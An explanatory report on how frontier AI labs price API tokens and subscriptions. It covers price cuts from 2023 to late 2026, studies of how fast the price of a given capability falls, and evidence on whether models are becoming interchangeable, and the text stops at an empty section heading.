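# Falling token prices and the pricing power of frontier AI labs

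## How do AI companies charge for tokens, and what have they charged?

Large language models are programs that read text and write text in reply. A small group of companies, called frontier labs, trains models at or near the highest capability available. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The labs sell access to their models in two ways. Most individuals and office workers pay a monthly subscription for an app such as ChatGPT or Claude. Software developers connect their own programs to a model through an interface called an API and pay for the amount of text that goes in and comes out. Text is measured in tokens of roughly three to four characters each, and the labs publish their prices in dollars per million tokens.

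By most measures, the price of a given level of capability has fallen at least several-fold a year. OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices several times between July and September 2026, and two of the cuts came on the same day. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the corporate-card company Ramp, told Nolan (2026, *What AI slowdown?*) that the two labs were in a price war that was eroding their ability to profit. Kharazian said that more optimistic investors expect better models to provide more value and therefore cost more.

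### What goes on the bill

Three kinds of token carry three prices. Input tokens are the text a developer sends: instructions, documents, the conversation so far. Output tokens are what the model writes, including any reasoning it writes before its answer. Cache reads are input that the model has already processed and reads again. OpenAI gives the charge as a plain sum:

charge = (input tokens × input rate + cached tokens × cached rate + output tokens × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000

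Output tokens cost more than input tokens because of how the models run. Chips can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but they have to produce a reply one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token they fetch the model's parameters from memory again, which leaves much of their capacity for arithmetic unused. OpenAI engineers quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) say that moving data around in memory can leave processors idle. Engineering alone does not determine the price ratio, though. GPT-4's output cost twice as much as its input, GPT-5.6 Sol's cost six times as much at launch, and Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input on its current models.

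A model keeps nothing between requests, so each request has to include the whole conversation again. An agent (a model that works through a long task by running tools and reading the results) may send the same growing transcript hundreds of times. With caching, the lab stores the intermediate results of processing that text and charges less for reusing them. At Anthropic, a cache read normally costs 10% of the input price. Storing the text costs 1.25 times the input price for five minutes, or twice the input price for an hour. The five-minute option pays for itself after one reuse (1.25 + 0.1 is less than 2) and the one-hour option after two. OpenAI adopted similar terms with GPT-5.6, according to a launch notice that Willison quotes.

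These prices are starting points, and the same model can cost more if the buyer wants a faster response. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gives the price of a million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra as $20 in a slow batch, $40 as standard, $80 in a fast mode and $120 in an "Ultrafast" mode, which rises to $240 in March 2027.

### One agent job at two prices

Suppose an agent uses a million tokens on a job, nearly all of them cache reads of its own transcript. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card effective 31 August, lists the same prices for Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Only the cache-read price differs. It is $1 per million tokens on Fable 5 and $0.25 on Fable 5.1, so the agent's rereading would cost a quarter as much on the newer model.

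| | Tokens | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 970,000 | $0.97 | $0.24 |
| Fresh input | 20,000 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Output | 10,000 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | $1.67 | $0.94 |

The job gets 44% cheaper while the two headline prices stay put. (If the agent also pays to store its fresh input for five minutes, the totals are $1.72 and $0.99, and the saving is 42%.)

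Max Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, estimates that the same change saves 70–75%. Woolf reasons that cache reads make up 96–99% of spending in agentic coding, so a 75% cut to their price applies to nearly the whole bill. In the example above, cache reads are 97% of the tokens but only 58% of the cost, because each output token costs fifty times as much as a cached one. For cache reads to reach 96% of the cost at Fable 5's prices, a session with the same 20,000 input and 10,000 output tokens would need about 16.8 million cache-read tokens. The agent would have to reread about 1,700 tokens for each one it writes, for example by rereading a 340,000-token transcript at every step and writing 200 tokens each time. Such sessions are possible but probably not typical.

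Anthropic's own figures support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* lists input and output prices 20% below those of Opus 5 and cache-read prices 60% below, and estimates that typical workloads cost 40% less. If cache reads are a share *s* of spending, the price changes alone save 0.2 + 0.4*s*, which equals 40% when *s* is one half. Anthropic's estimate also includes some savings from the model using fewer tokens, so the implied share is below half. The share may be higher for agents, since they use the cache more than other workloads do and Anthropic's estimate covers both, but half is still far below 96%.

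The cost of a job also depends on how many tokens it uses, which can outweigh a difference in list price. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025) reported that Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched Sonnet 4.5's best score on a software-engineering benchmark with 76% fewer output tokens. At $25 per million output tokens against Sonnet's $15, Opus's output cost 60% less. Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6 at the same token prices, according to The Decoder. Anthropic also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, starting with Opus 4.7, so a million tokens no longer covers the same amount of text as it did for earlier models.

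### How subscriptions fit in

Subscribers pay a flat fee for an allowance that the labs count in tokens or credits. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it raised the limits on some plans so that subscribers got roughly as many Opus tokens as they had had Sonnet tokens. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes a similar change alongside its July 2026 price cuts. Monthly fees and quotas stayed the same, but the cheaper models used fewer credits, so subscribers could get more work done.

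A subscription's token allowance can be worth far more than its fee. *Fable 5 Goes Paid* (Park, 2026) quotes Willison on using $110.42 worth of tokens in one day on a $100-a-month plan. A light user, however, may pay well above list price per token. The labs also decide which models the fee covers. *Claude Fable 5 Costs Double Opus But Stays Free Until June 22* reported that, at Fable 5's launch, Anthropic included the model in its subscriptions only through 22 June 2026, after which it would require separate usage credits.

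### Why a falling price settles little

A company has pricing power if it can charge well above the cost of serving one more request without losing most of its customers. It loses that power through commoditization, in which rival products become close substitutes, buyers choose among them mainly on price, and prices fall toward cost.

Both definitions compare price with cost, so a fall in price alone is not evidence of either. The textbook model of a profit-maximizing seller makes this exact. Let *c* be the cost of serving one more request, and let *e* be the price elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought drops when the seller's price rises by one percent. For *e* constant and above 1, the most profitable price is

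*p* = *c* × *e* / (*e* − 1)

With *e* = 2, the seller charges twice its cost. If better chips and software then halve the cost, the best price also halves, but the seller still charges twice its cost, so its pricing power hasn't changed. Competition lowers the markup instead. It gives customers alternatives, which raises *e*, and at *e* = 5 the best price is only 1.25 times cost. A price cut alone therefore doesn't show whether costs or pricing power fell. A rising list price is just as ambiguous, since it may reflect the higher cost of running a larger model.

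### The price history

OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for the largest version of GPT-3, its 2020 model, and lowered that to $20 in September 2022. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was much better but more expensive, at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. *Falling LLM Token Prices and What They Mean for AI Companies* (Andrew Ng, 2024) tracked a blended price that assumes 80% input and 20% output, which fell from $36 for GPT-4 to $14 for GPT-4 Turbo, $7 for GPT-4o and $4 after GPT-4o's price cut in August 2024. *Higher Performance, Lower Prices* (2024) reported that Google cut the price of Gemini 1.5 Flash by about 75% at around the same time. In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of o3, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, by 80%.

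Anthropic was slower to cut prices. Its Japanese price page, *価格設定*, lists both Opus 3 and Opus 4 at $15 for input, and Opus 4 at $75 for output. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic lowered its Opus prices to $5 and $25, which The Decoder's headline described as a cut of two thirds. The company said it wanted to make Opus-level capability accessible to more users. It then kept the same rates for Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5, so for about ten months Opus buyers got better models at the same price.

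The table gives the main list prices. Its last column shows what the million-token job above would cost at each model's rates if every model used the same token counts. In practice, the counts differ between models.

| Date | Model | Input / output / cache read | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $30 / $60 | – |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o, after cut | $2.50 / $10 | – |
| August 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash, after cut | $0.15 / $0.60 | – |
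| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | $15 / $75 / $1.50 | $2.51 |
| June 2025 | o3, after cut | $2 / $8 | – |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | $1.25 / $10 | – |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $5 / $25 / $0.50 | $0.84 |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $5 / $30 / $0.50 | $0.89 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $10 / $50 / $1 | $1.67 |
| 26 June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 / $0.50 | $0.89 |
| 26 June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 / $0.10 | $0.18 |
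| 30 June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 / $10 / $0.20 | $0.33 |
| 30 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, after cut | $0.20 / $1.20 / $0.02 | $0.04 |
| 21 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, promotion | $4 / $20 / $0.40 | $0.67 |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 / $0.25 | $0.94 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 / $1 | $1.67 |
| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 / $0.20 | $0.33 |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 / $0.20 | $0.47 |
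| 29 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 / $0.10 | $0.24 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 / $0.20 | $0.75 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 / $0.40 | $0.95 |

OpenAI's flagship prices rose for about a year. GPT-5.5 cost twice as much as its predecessor, GPT-5.4, according to gentic.news' *OpenAI GPT-5.5 Pricing Doubles to $5/$30 per 1M Tokens*. It cost four times as much as GPT-5 for input and three times as much for output. The input price then doubled again with GPT-6 Astra. Part of the rise reflects a change in what "flagship" refers to, since Astra introduced a tier above Sol, much as Fable had introduced one above Opus. OpenAI defended Astra's price by saying that the model lowers the cost per task because it needs fewer tokens and retries.

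The price cuts of summer 2026 began with smaller models. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its smallest current model, by 80% and that of the mid-sized Terra by 20%, but left Sol's price unchanged. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that the cuts came only three weeks after the models' introduction, though such cuts often take months, and mentioned pressure from cheaper Chinese models. OpenAI attributed the cuts to efficiency. It said that using Sol to rewrite the low-level code that runs its models had helped lower the cost of serving by 20%, and that Sol's experiments had made token generation over 15% more efficient. Gains of that size would cover Terra's cut but fall well short of Luna's, which OpenAI explained more vaguely by citing years of improvements in building and serving models.

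Three more price cuts followed in August. Anthropic had launched Sonnet 5 at a temporary $2 and $10, and on 10 August it cancelled the planned increase. Its rate card at the end of the month lists those prices as standard, a third below Sonnet 4.6. In mid-August Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash at half its predecessor's price, according to *多家美国人工智能公司密集宣布降价* (2026) in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻. OpenAI discounted Sol on 21 August. *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, shows a promotional cut of a fifth for input and a third for output. OpenAI's price list later gave 30 November as the promotion's end date.

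Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September at the same base price, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported, and cut only the price of cache reads. Three weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol cost half the promotional price of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cost a fifth less than Opus 5. Both companies said, as Nolan recorded, that their models had become cheaper to run and that they were passing on the savings. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why they passed on so much. Woolf reads the sequence as tit-for-tat between the two. A week later, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol, which Woolf considered a dud, with GPT-6.1 Sol and halved the cache-read price.

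By November the labs had also cut the headline prices of their top-tier models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the new model at $8 and $40, down from $10 and $50, and OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. The labs' most expensive general models had also matched in September, at $10 and $50. Anthropic charges half as much as OpenAI for cache reads, a difference of 20 cents on the example job.

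## How fast is the price of a given capability falling?

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 at a blended price of $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, a Microsoft model that cost 12 cents per million tokens matched GPT-4's score on a hard science test. This fall spans the products of five companies, so no single price list shows it. Researchers measure it by fixing a level of capability and tracking the lowest price at which any model reaches it.

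### The cheapest model at a fixed score

In the threshold method, a researcher picks a benchmark (a standard test for models) and a target score. The researcher goes through the models that reach that score in order of release and keeps each one that is cheaper than all the earlier ones. Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the kept models' prices over time gives a rate of decline.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published a study in March 2025 of how fast the price of a given level of AI performance was falling. One of its series tracks the price of matching GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. Epoch calculated prices by assuming three input tokens for every output token.

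| Date | Cheapest model so far | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | 33% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 50% |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | 36% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 33% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 39% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 53% |

The fitted line falls 40-fold a year. A line from the first price to the last would fall about 27-fold a year, so the estimate depends a good deal on the few models in between.

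Epoch AI measured the price of reaching a range of scores on six benchmarks and found that it fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. A rate close to 900-fold comes from the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, which fell from $7.50 to $0.12 across four models in seven months. The regression extends that roughly 60-fold drop to a full year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines had all come in the latest year of data and might not last.

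*Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024) had found a slower and steadier fall four months earlier. Appenzeller, who works at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, used MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to measure capability. In November 2021, GPT-3 was the only public model that could score 42, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, the cheapest model that could do so was Llama 3.2 3B, at $0.06, a thousandfold drop, or tenfold a year. At a score of 83, which no model reached before GPT-4, the price fell 62-fold in about 20 months, or twelvefold a year.

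### Counting the tokens a model uses

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, which makes their prices per token misleading, and Epoch AI left them out of its 2025 study for that reason. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, included them by measuring what it costs to run a whole benchmark: the tokens each model used, multiplied by the prices at the time. They then fitted

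log(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

where logit(score) is the logarithm of *score* / (1 − *score*). It stretches the scale near 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. β₂ gives the rate at which cost changes when the score stays the same.

Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of achieving a given score on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering fell five- to tenfold a year. This estimate covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. With all models included, the fall was smaller by almost a factor of two. The software-engineering estimate is much less certain than the others because it uses only 21 prices.

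Epoch AI revisited the subject in September 2026, this time counting tokens and including reasoning models. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, from 2023 onward. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report declines of 50–52% a quarter for mathematics and 39–43% for games.

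Their main example starts with a version of o3 that OpenAI released on 31 January 2025, which could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. GPT-5.6 Luna later matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop in under 18 months. The figure probably reflects Luna's price after the 80% cut of 30 July 2026. At Luna's launch price of $6 per million output tokens, $0.0004 would buy at most 67 tokens, which allows little reasoning about a physics question. If so, the cut alone accounts for a factor of five in the drop.

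The decline also slows as a capability ages. When a model first reaches a score, the cost of matching that score falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that labs may briefly charge a premium for new capabilities. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar split by difficulty. Cost fell 31-fold a year among models in their highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest.

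### What makes a given capability cheaper?

Appenzeller lists several technical causes of the price decline. Newer chips do more computation per dollar. Quantization stores a model's parameters in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so chips move less data and do simpler arithmetic. Better software also reduces the computation and memory traffic per token. Small models can now do what only large ones used to, mainly because developers train them on far more text. By late 2024, a model with one billion parameters could outperform a 175-billion-parameter model from three years earlier. Many newer models also use a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters to process each token. Gundlach and colleagues found that many of the best-value open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, use this design.

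Appenzeller also lists competition as a cause. Several companies can host the same open-weight model, which limits what any of them can charge. Gundlach and colleagues reasoned that open-weight models therefore sell at close to the cost of running them, so their prices mostly follow technology rather than margins. They divided the fall in those prices by the fall in hardware prices. This left a decline of about threefold a year, which they attribute to algorithms, in a broad sense that includes better training data. Closed models' prices fell somewhat faster than open models', a difference they attribute to competition.

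This decomposition assumes that the hosts of open-weight models did not cut their margins during the period. If they did, some of the threefold gain came from competition. Epoch AI's 2025 study found no clear evidence on whether shrinking margins explained some of the price drops. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils Lehr argued that prices fall partly because investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss.

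### Following the whole market

A statistical agency measuring inflation needs to track prices across a whole market, not just those of the cheapest models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares two ways of doing this for text and code models. A matched-model index compares each model's price with its price a month earlier. A hedonic index uses a regression of price on capability and date to estimate how much the price changed for the same capability.

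An imaginary market with three models shows how far the methods can disagree.

| Model | Capability | January price | July price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $4 | $4 |
| B | 2 | $8 | $8 |
| C | 2 | not yet on sale | $4 |

By the threshold method, a capability of 2 cost $8 in January and $4 in July, a fall of 50%. The matched-model index shows no change, because A and B cost the same as before and C has no January price to compare with. For the hedonic index, one fits

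log(price) = α + β × capability + δ × July

to the five prices, with "July" equal to 1 for the July prices and 0 for the January ones. The best fit puts July prices 18% lower at the same capability. It lands between the other two answers because C's low price counts, but so does B's high one.

Zhu applied these methods to 21,024 list prices. No benchmark covers every model, so Zhu combined scores from 64 benchmarks into a single capability scale, allowing for how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by about 7% a year and the hedonic index by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole hedonic decline came from better models arriving at similar prices.

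The fall was also uneven, with half of it coming in two months, February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data in February, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano in September. From January to July 2026, the central estimate is that the index rose 5%, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 32% rise.

The study period ends before the price cuts that began on 30 July. Zhu collected August prices from live web pages but used archived pages for earlier months. This change of source replaced nearly all of the listings, so Zhu left August out of the main result. Including it would raise the estimated annual decline to 52%, mostly because of the change of source.

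The capability scale is a larger worry. If a model's training data contain a benchmark's questions, which is called contamination, its score overstates its ability. Zhu was able to check nine of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones on the scale. Six behaved differently for models from different years, as they would if they were contaminated, though other differences between the years could also be the cause. Leaving out those six slowed the estimated price decline to between 29% and 32% a year, and in two of the three versions of that calculation, the interval includes zero decline. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but the estimate could still change because a price index depends on how much better one model is than another.

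### Why the estimates differ

| What the researchers tracked | Period | Fall per year | In percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model at GPT-3's MMLU score | 2021–2024 | 10-fold | 90% |
| Cheapest model, six benchmarks | 2021–2025 | 9- to 900-fold | 89–99.9% |
| Cost of running a benchmark, best-value models | 2024–2025 | 5- to 10-fold | 80–90% |
| Cheapest way to reach a score, five benchmarks | 2023–2026 | 13-fold | 92% |
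| OECD quality-adjusted index | March 2023–January 2025 | 2.4-fold | 59% |
| Hedonic index | January 2025–July 2026 | 1.7-fold | 40% |
| Matched-model index | January 2025–July 2026 | 1.1-fold | 7% |

The OECD built its index from model characteristics, prices and providers. The index covers other kinds of AI models as well as those for text and code, and according to Zhu, it fell by about 80% over its whole period.

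The threshold studies follow the cheapest model while the indices average over the market, but that difference can explain only part of the gap. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above the median capability of January 2025, and it fell by 37% a year. For models above the 75th percentile, it fell by 57%, which is still far slower than 13-fold.

The choice of thresholds probably explains more. Epoch AI's 2026 study tracks the cost of reaching a given score from the moment a model first reaches it, when prices drop fastest. Several models had already passed Zhu's cutoffs when the window opened, and the window includes the seven months in 2026 when prices were flat. Epoch AI also measured the cost per question, so its rate includes savings from models that need fewer tokens, which a price per token doesn't capture.

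The estimated rate also depends on how much weight each model gets. Zhu's main indices count a little-used model as much as a popular one. Zhu had 2025 usage data for 56 models from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends requests to many companies' models. The hedonic index for these models fell sevenfold a year when they counted equally, and about 21-fold when weighted by the tokens they processed. This is a small group in a single year, but it suggests that little-used models make the main indices fall more slowly.

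Contamination could bias the threshold studies too. If a small, cheap model was trained on the test questions, it will seem to match a much better model, and the price of that capability will seem to fall sharply. Appenzeller and Epoch AI both acknowledge the problem, but neither corrects for it.

The best estimate is probably that the price of a given capability falls five- to thirteenfold a year for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. A buyer who stayed with the same model saw almost none of that decline before the summer of 2026.

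### List prices and prices paid

All of these studies use published prices, but many large customers get discounts. Data on actual payments point to a steep fall in 2026. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the effective price businesses pay for tokens had dropped 41% since March, according to Ramp. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) found several public indexes also falling in October, but noted that no single token price captures all activity.

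The cloud company Vercel publishes a more detailed series. Its gateway passes requests on to many labs' models, so it can calculate the average price customers pay. That average rose almost 20% in May, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). After a flat June, it fell 13.6% in July (Vercel, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%*, 2026) and another 23.2% in August (Kitson, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, 2026). By Vercel's October report, it stood at 43.3% of its April level, according to Woolf. These figures imply that the average fell by almost half in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

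But the average price per token can fall without any price cuts if customers move to cheaper models. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models accounted for 29% of tokens in June but less than 4% of spending, so their tokens cost at most about a tenth as much as other tokens. By August, their share of tokens had grown to 56%. At June's prices, that shift alone would have lowered the average by about a third, which is how much it fell over those two months. The drop may therefore owe more to switching than to price cuts.

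### Why bills can rise while tokens get cheaper

Customers can spend more even as the price per token falls steeply, if they give models more or longer tasks or move to more expensive models.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell, but the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the newest models were larger and reasoned at greater length. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that scores on GPQA Diamond would have improved only half as fast if the cost of running the test had stayed constant.

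Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task across the market, but the result is inconclusive. One version of the index rose at an annual log rate of 0.31, another rose at 0.79 and a third fell at 0.48, all with intervals that include zero. The main weakness is the data on token use, which come from a single measurement in July or August 2026. Zhu had to apply that measurement to every earlier month, so the index can't reflect changes in how many tokens a given model uses. The index also covers only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data, so it is a poor test of the 13-fold estimate.

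Vercel's customers increased their spending through most of 2026. In May they used 20% more tokens than in April but spent 43% more, so they were choosing more expensive tokens. In July the average price fell, but spending still grew 37%, which implies that they used almost 60% more tokens than in June. Woolf attributes this to models getting better faster than they are getting cheaper.

That growth may have slowed since. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written digest of a TechCrunch report, puts growth in businesses' AI spending at 1.5% across August and September, down from 42% in July, while token volumes kept rising. If those figures are right, cheaper tokens offset nearly all the growth in use.

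## Are AI models becoming interchangeable?

The average price paid on Vercel's gateway fell in the summer of 2026, probably more because customers switched to cheaper models than because of price cuts. Buyers who switch that readily may not care much whose model they use. Fradkin (2025) argues in *Demand for LLMs* that a lab can escape commoditization if customers prefer different models for different purposes. It can then charge above cost even in months when a rival has the better model.

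### The case for commoditization

Woolf argues that models have become "more of a commodity" since November 2025. A programmer can try a new one by flipping a toggle in a coding tool, or by changing one line of text in a program that uses the marketplace OpenRouter. Woolf finds new models hard to tell apart except by subjective feel, and concludes that there is "little moat", meaning little protects a lab from competitors.

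The labs also compete with a growing number of companies that host open-weight models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) counted 90 companies that had hosted models on OpenRouter by December 2025, up from 27 in November 2024. Fourteen open models had at least ten hosts each, while most closed models had only one. Fireworks, one of these hosts, now processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). That is twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March.

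The 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna suggests that this competition affects the labs' prices. Woolf points out that without the cut, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on OpenAI's published chart of model quality against cost per task. The efficiency gains OpenAI reported account for only part of the cut.

### How far open-weight models lag

The case also depends on rivals catching up quickly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. That put it 93 days behind, because Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level in September. The best American open-weight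 model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

It isn't clear that the lag is shrinking. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. At their releases, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 95, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 and Ergo 175. Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis conclude that the lag is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the time open models took to match the first leading closed model halves with each era. DeepSeek needed 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, and Moonshot needed 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the current era. But three eras are a small sample, and open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which outscored Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's own tests.

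Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are, because developers can train models to do well on those tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI puts the average lag in 2026 at four months on its general index, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in hacking and computer security. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 outscored Fable 5 on their tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it.

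### Chinese models in American companies

Some large buyers have decided that open models are good enough. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China spent seven months examining why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Their chairmen concluded that the models are cheap, easy to customize and competitive with leading American systems. The committees studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that these companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

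Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One of them handles about 80,000 customer-support interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, according to the same source. For these jobs, then, the companies pay for computing but not for the model.

The committees picked the three companies as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common the practice is. The committees also found that once a company has built a model into its products, replacing it can take months of work. The supply of free models may not last, since some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

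### What buyers choose

Demirer and colleagues tested whether buyers treat models as interchangeable. They collected prices and daily token counts from OpenRouter's public pages and matched the models to an index of benchmark scores. They also used records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which show how much each corporate customer used each model from July 2023 to June 2025. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft, and a third works at both Amazon and Boston University. Microsoft and Amazon both sell access to models.

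One study found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores. The figure comes from a regression of the logarithm of price on score, openness and other traits across 152 models. In the fuller versions of the regression, the coefficient on openness is about −2, so an open model costs about 14% (e⁻²) as much as a comparable closed model.

Open models would have nearly the whole market if buyers cared only about price and benchmark scores, but their share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August and fell back to 25% by December. (Demirer and colleagues put the share consistently below 30% in their paper's introduction, but their own weekly data contradict this.) They attribute the fall to popular closed models such as xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, which was cheap, and free in at least one coding app. So buyers did respond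 to price, but some chose a cheap closed model.

None of the ten most-used models of December 2025 had existed in February, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the marketplace at some point in the year. Interchangeable models would produce this kind of turnover, but many buyers switched between models of the same brand. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other events in the same weeks.

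Companies on Azure also mostly stayed with one model. The share that used several models in a month rose from about 25% to 50% in two years, but for most of those companies, a single model still accounted for over 90% of use. Demirer and colleagues take this to mean that companies try other models without relying on them. However, Azure's main closed models at the time came from OpenAI and xAI, so a company that used GPT-4o on Azure and Claude through Amazon would count as using one model. Fradkin found that coding apps on OpenRouter use a mix of models, but each app combines the choices of many users, who may each prefer one model.

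Neither dataset represents the whole market. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and startups, and programming accounts for nearly half of its tokens. Still, its data show that the need for a top model varies by task. Programmers used models averaging 0.51 on the benchmark index, while people translating text used models averaging 0.32. The best available model scored over 0.7, but about 90% of all tokens went to models scoring 0.6 or less. For most of this work, several companies' models were probably good enough.

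### The same model from different hosts

Even hosts of the same open-weight model, which sell nearly the same product, differ in price and service. *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested the hosts of six open models by sending them questions through a marketplace. For a single model, prices differed by up to 8.8-fold and response times by up to 68-fold. Accuracy also varied, with Llama 3.3 70B scoring 40% on a set of multi-step math problems with one host and 75% with another. Hosts can compress a model's weights to different degrees and run it on different software, and some cut off long answers.

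More expensive hosts were consistently faster, but not more accurate or more often available. In 5 of 18 combinations of model and task, the cheapest host's accuracy was more than five percentage points below the best host's. Buyers who tested the hosts first could save a median of 50% compared with the most expensive one, without losing more than five points of accuracy. Some tests used few questions, so the exact accuracy gaps are uncertain. Still, buyers have good reason not to switch to the cheapest host based on price alone.

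### How strongly do buyers respond to price?

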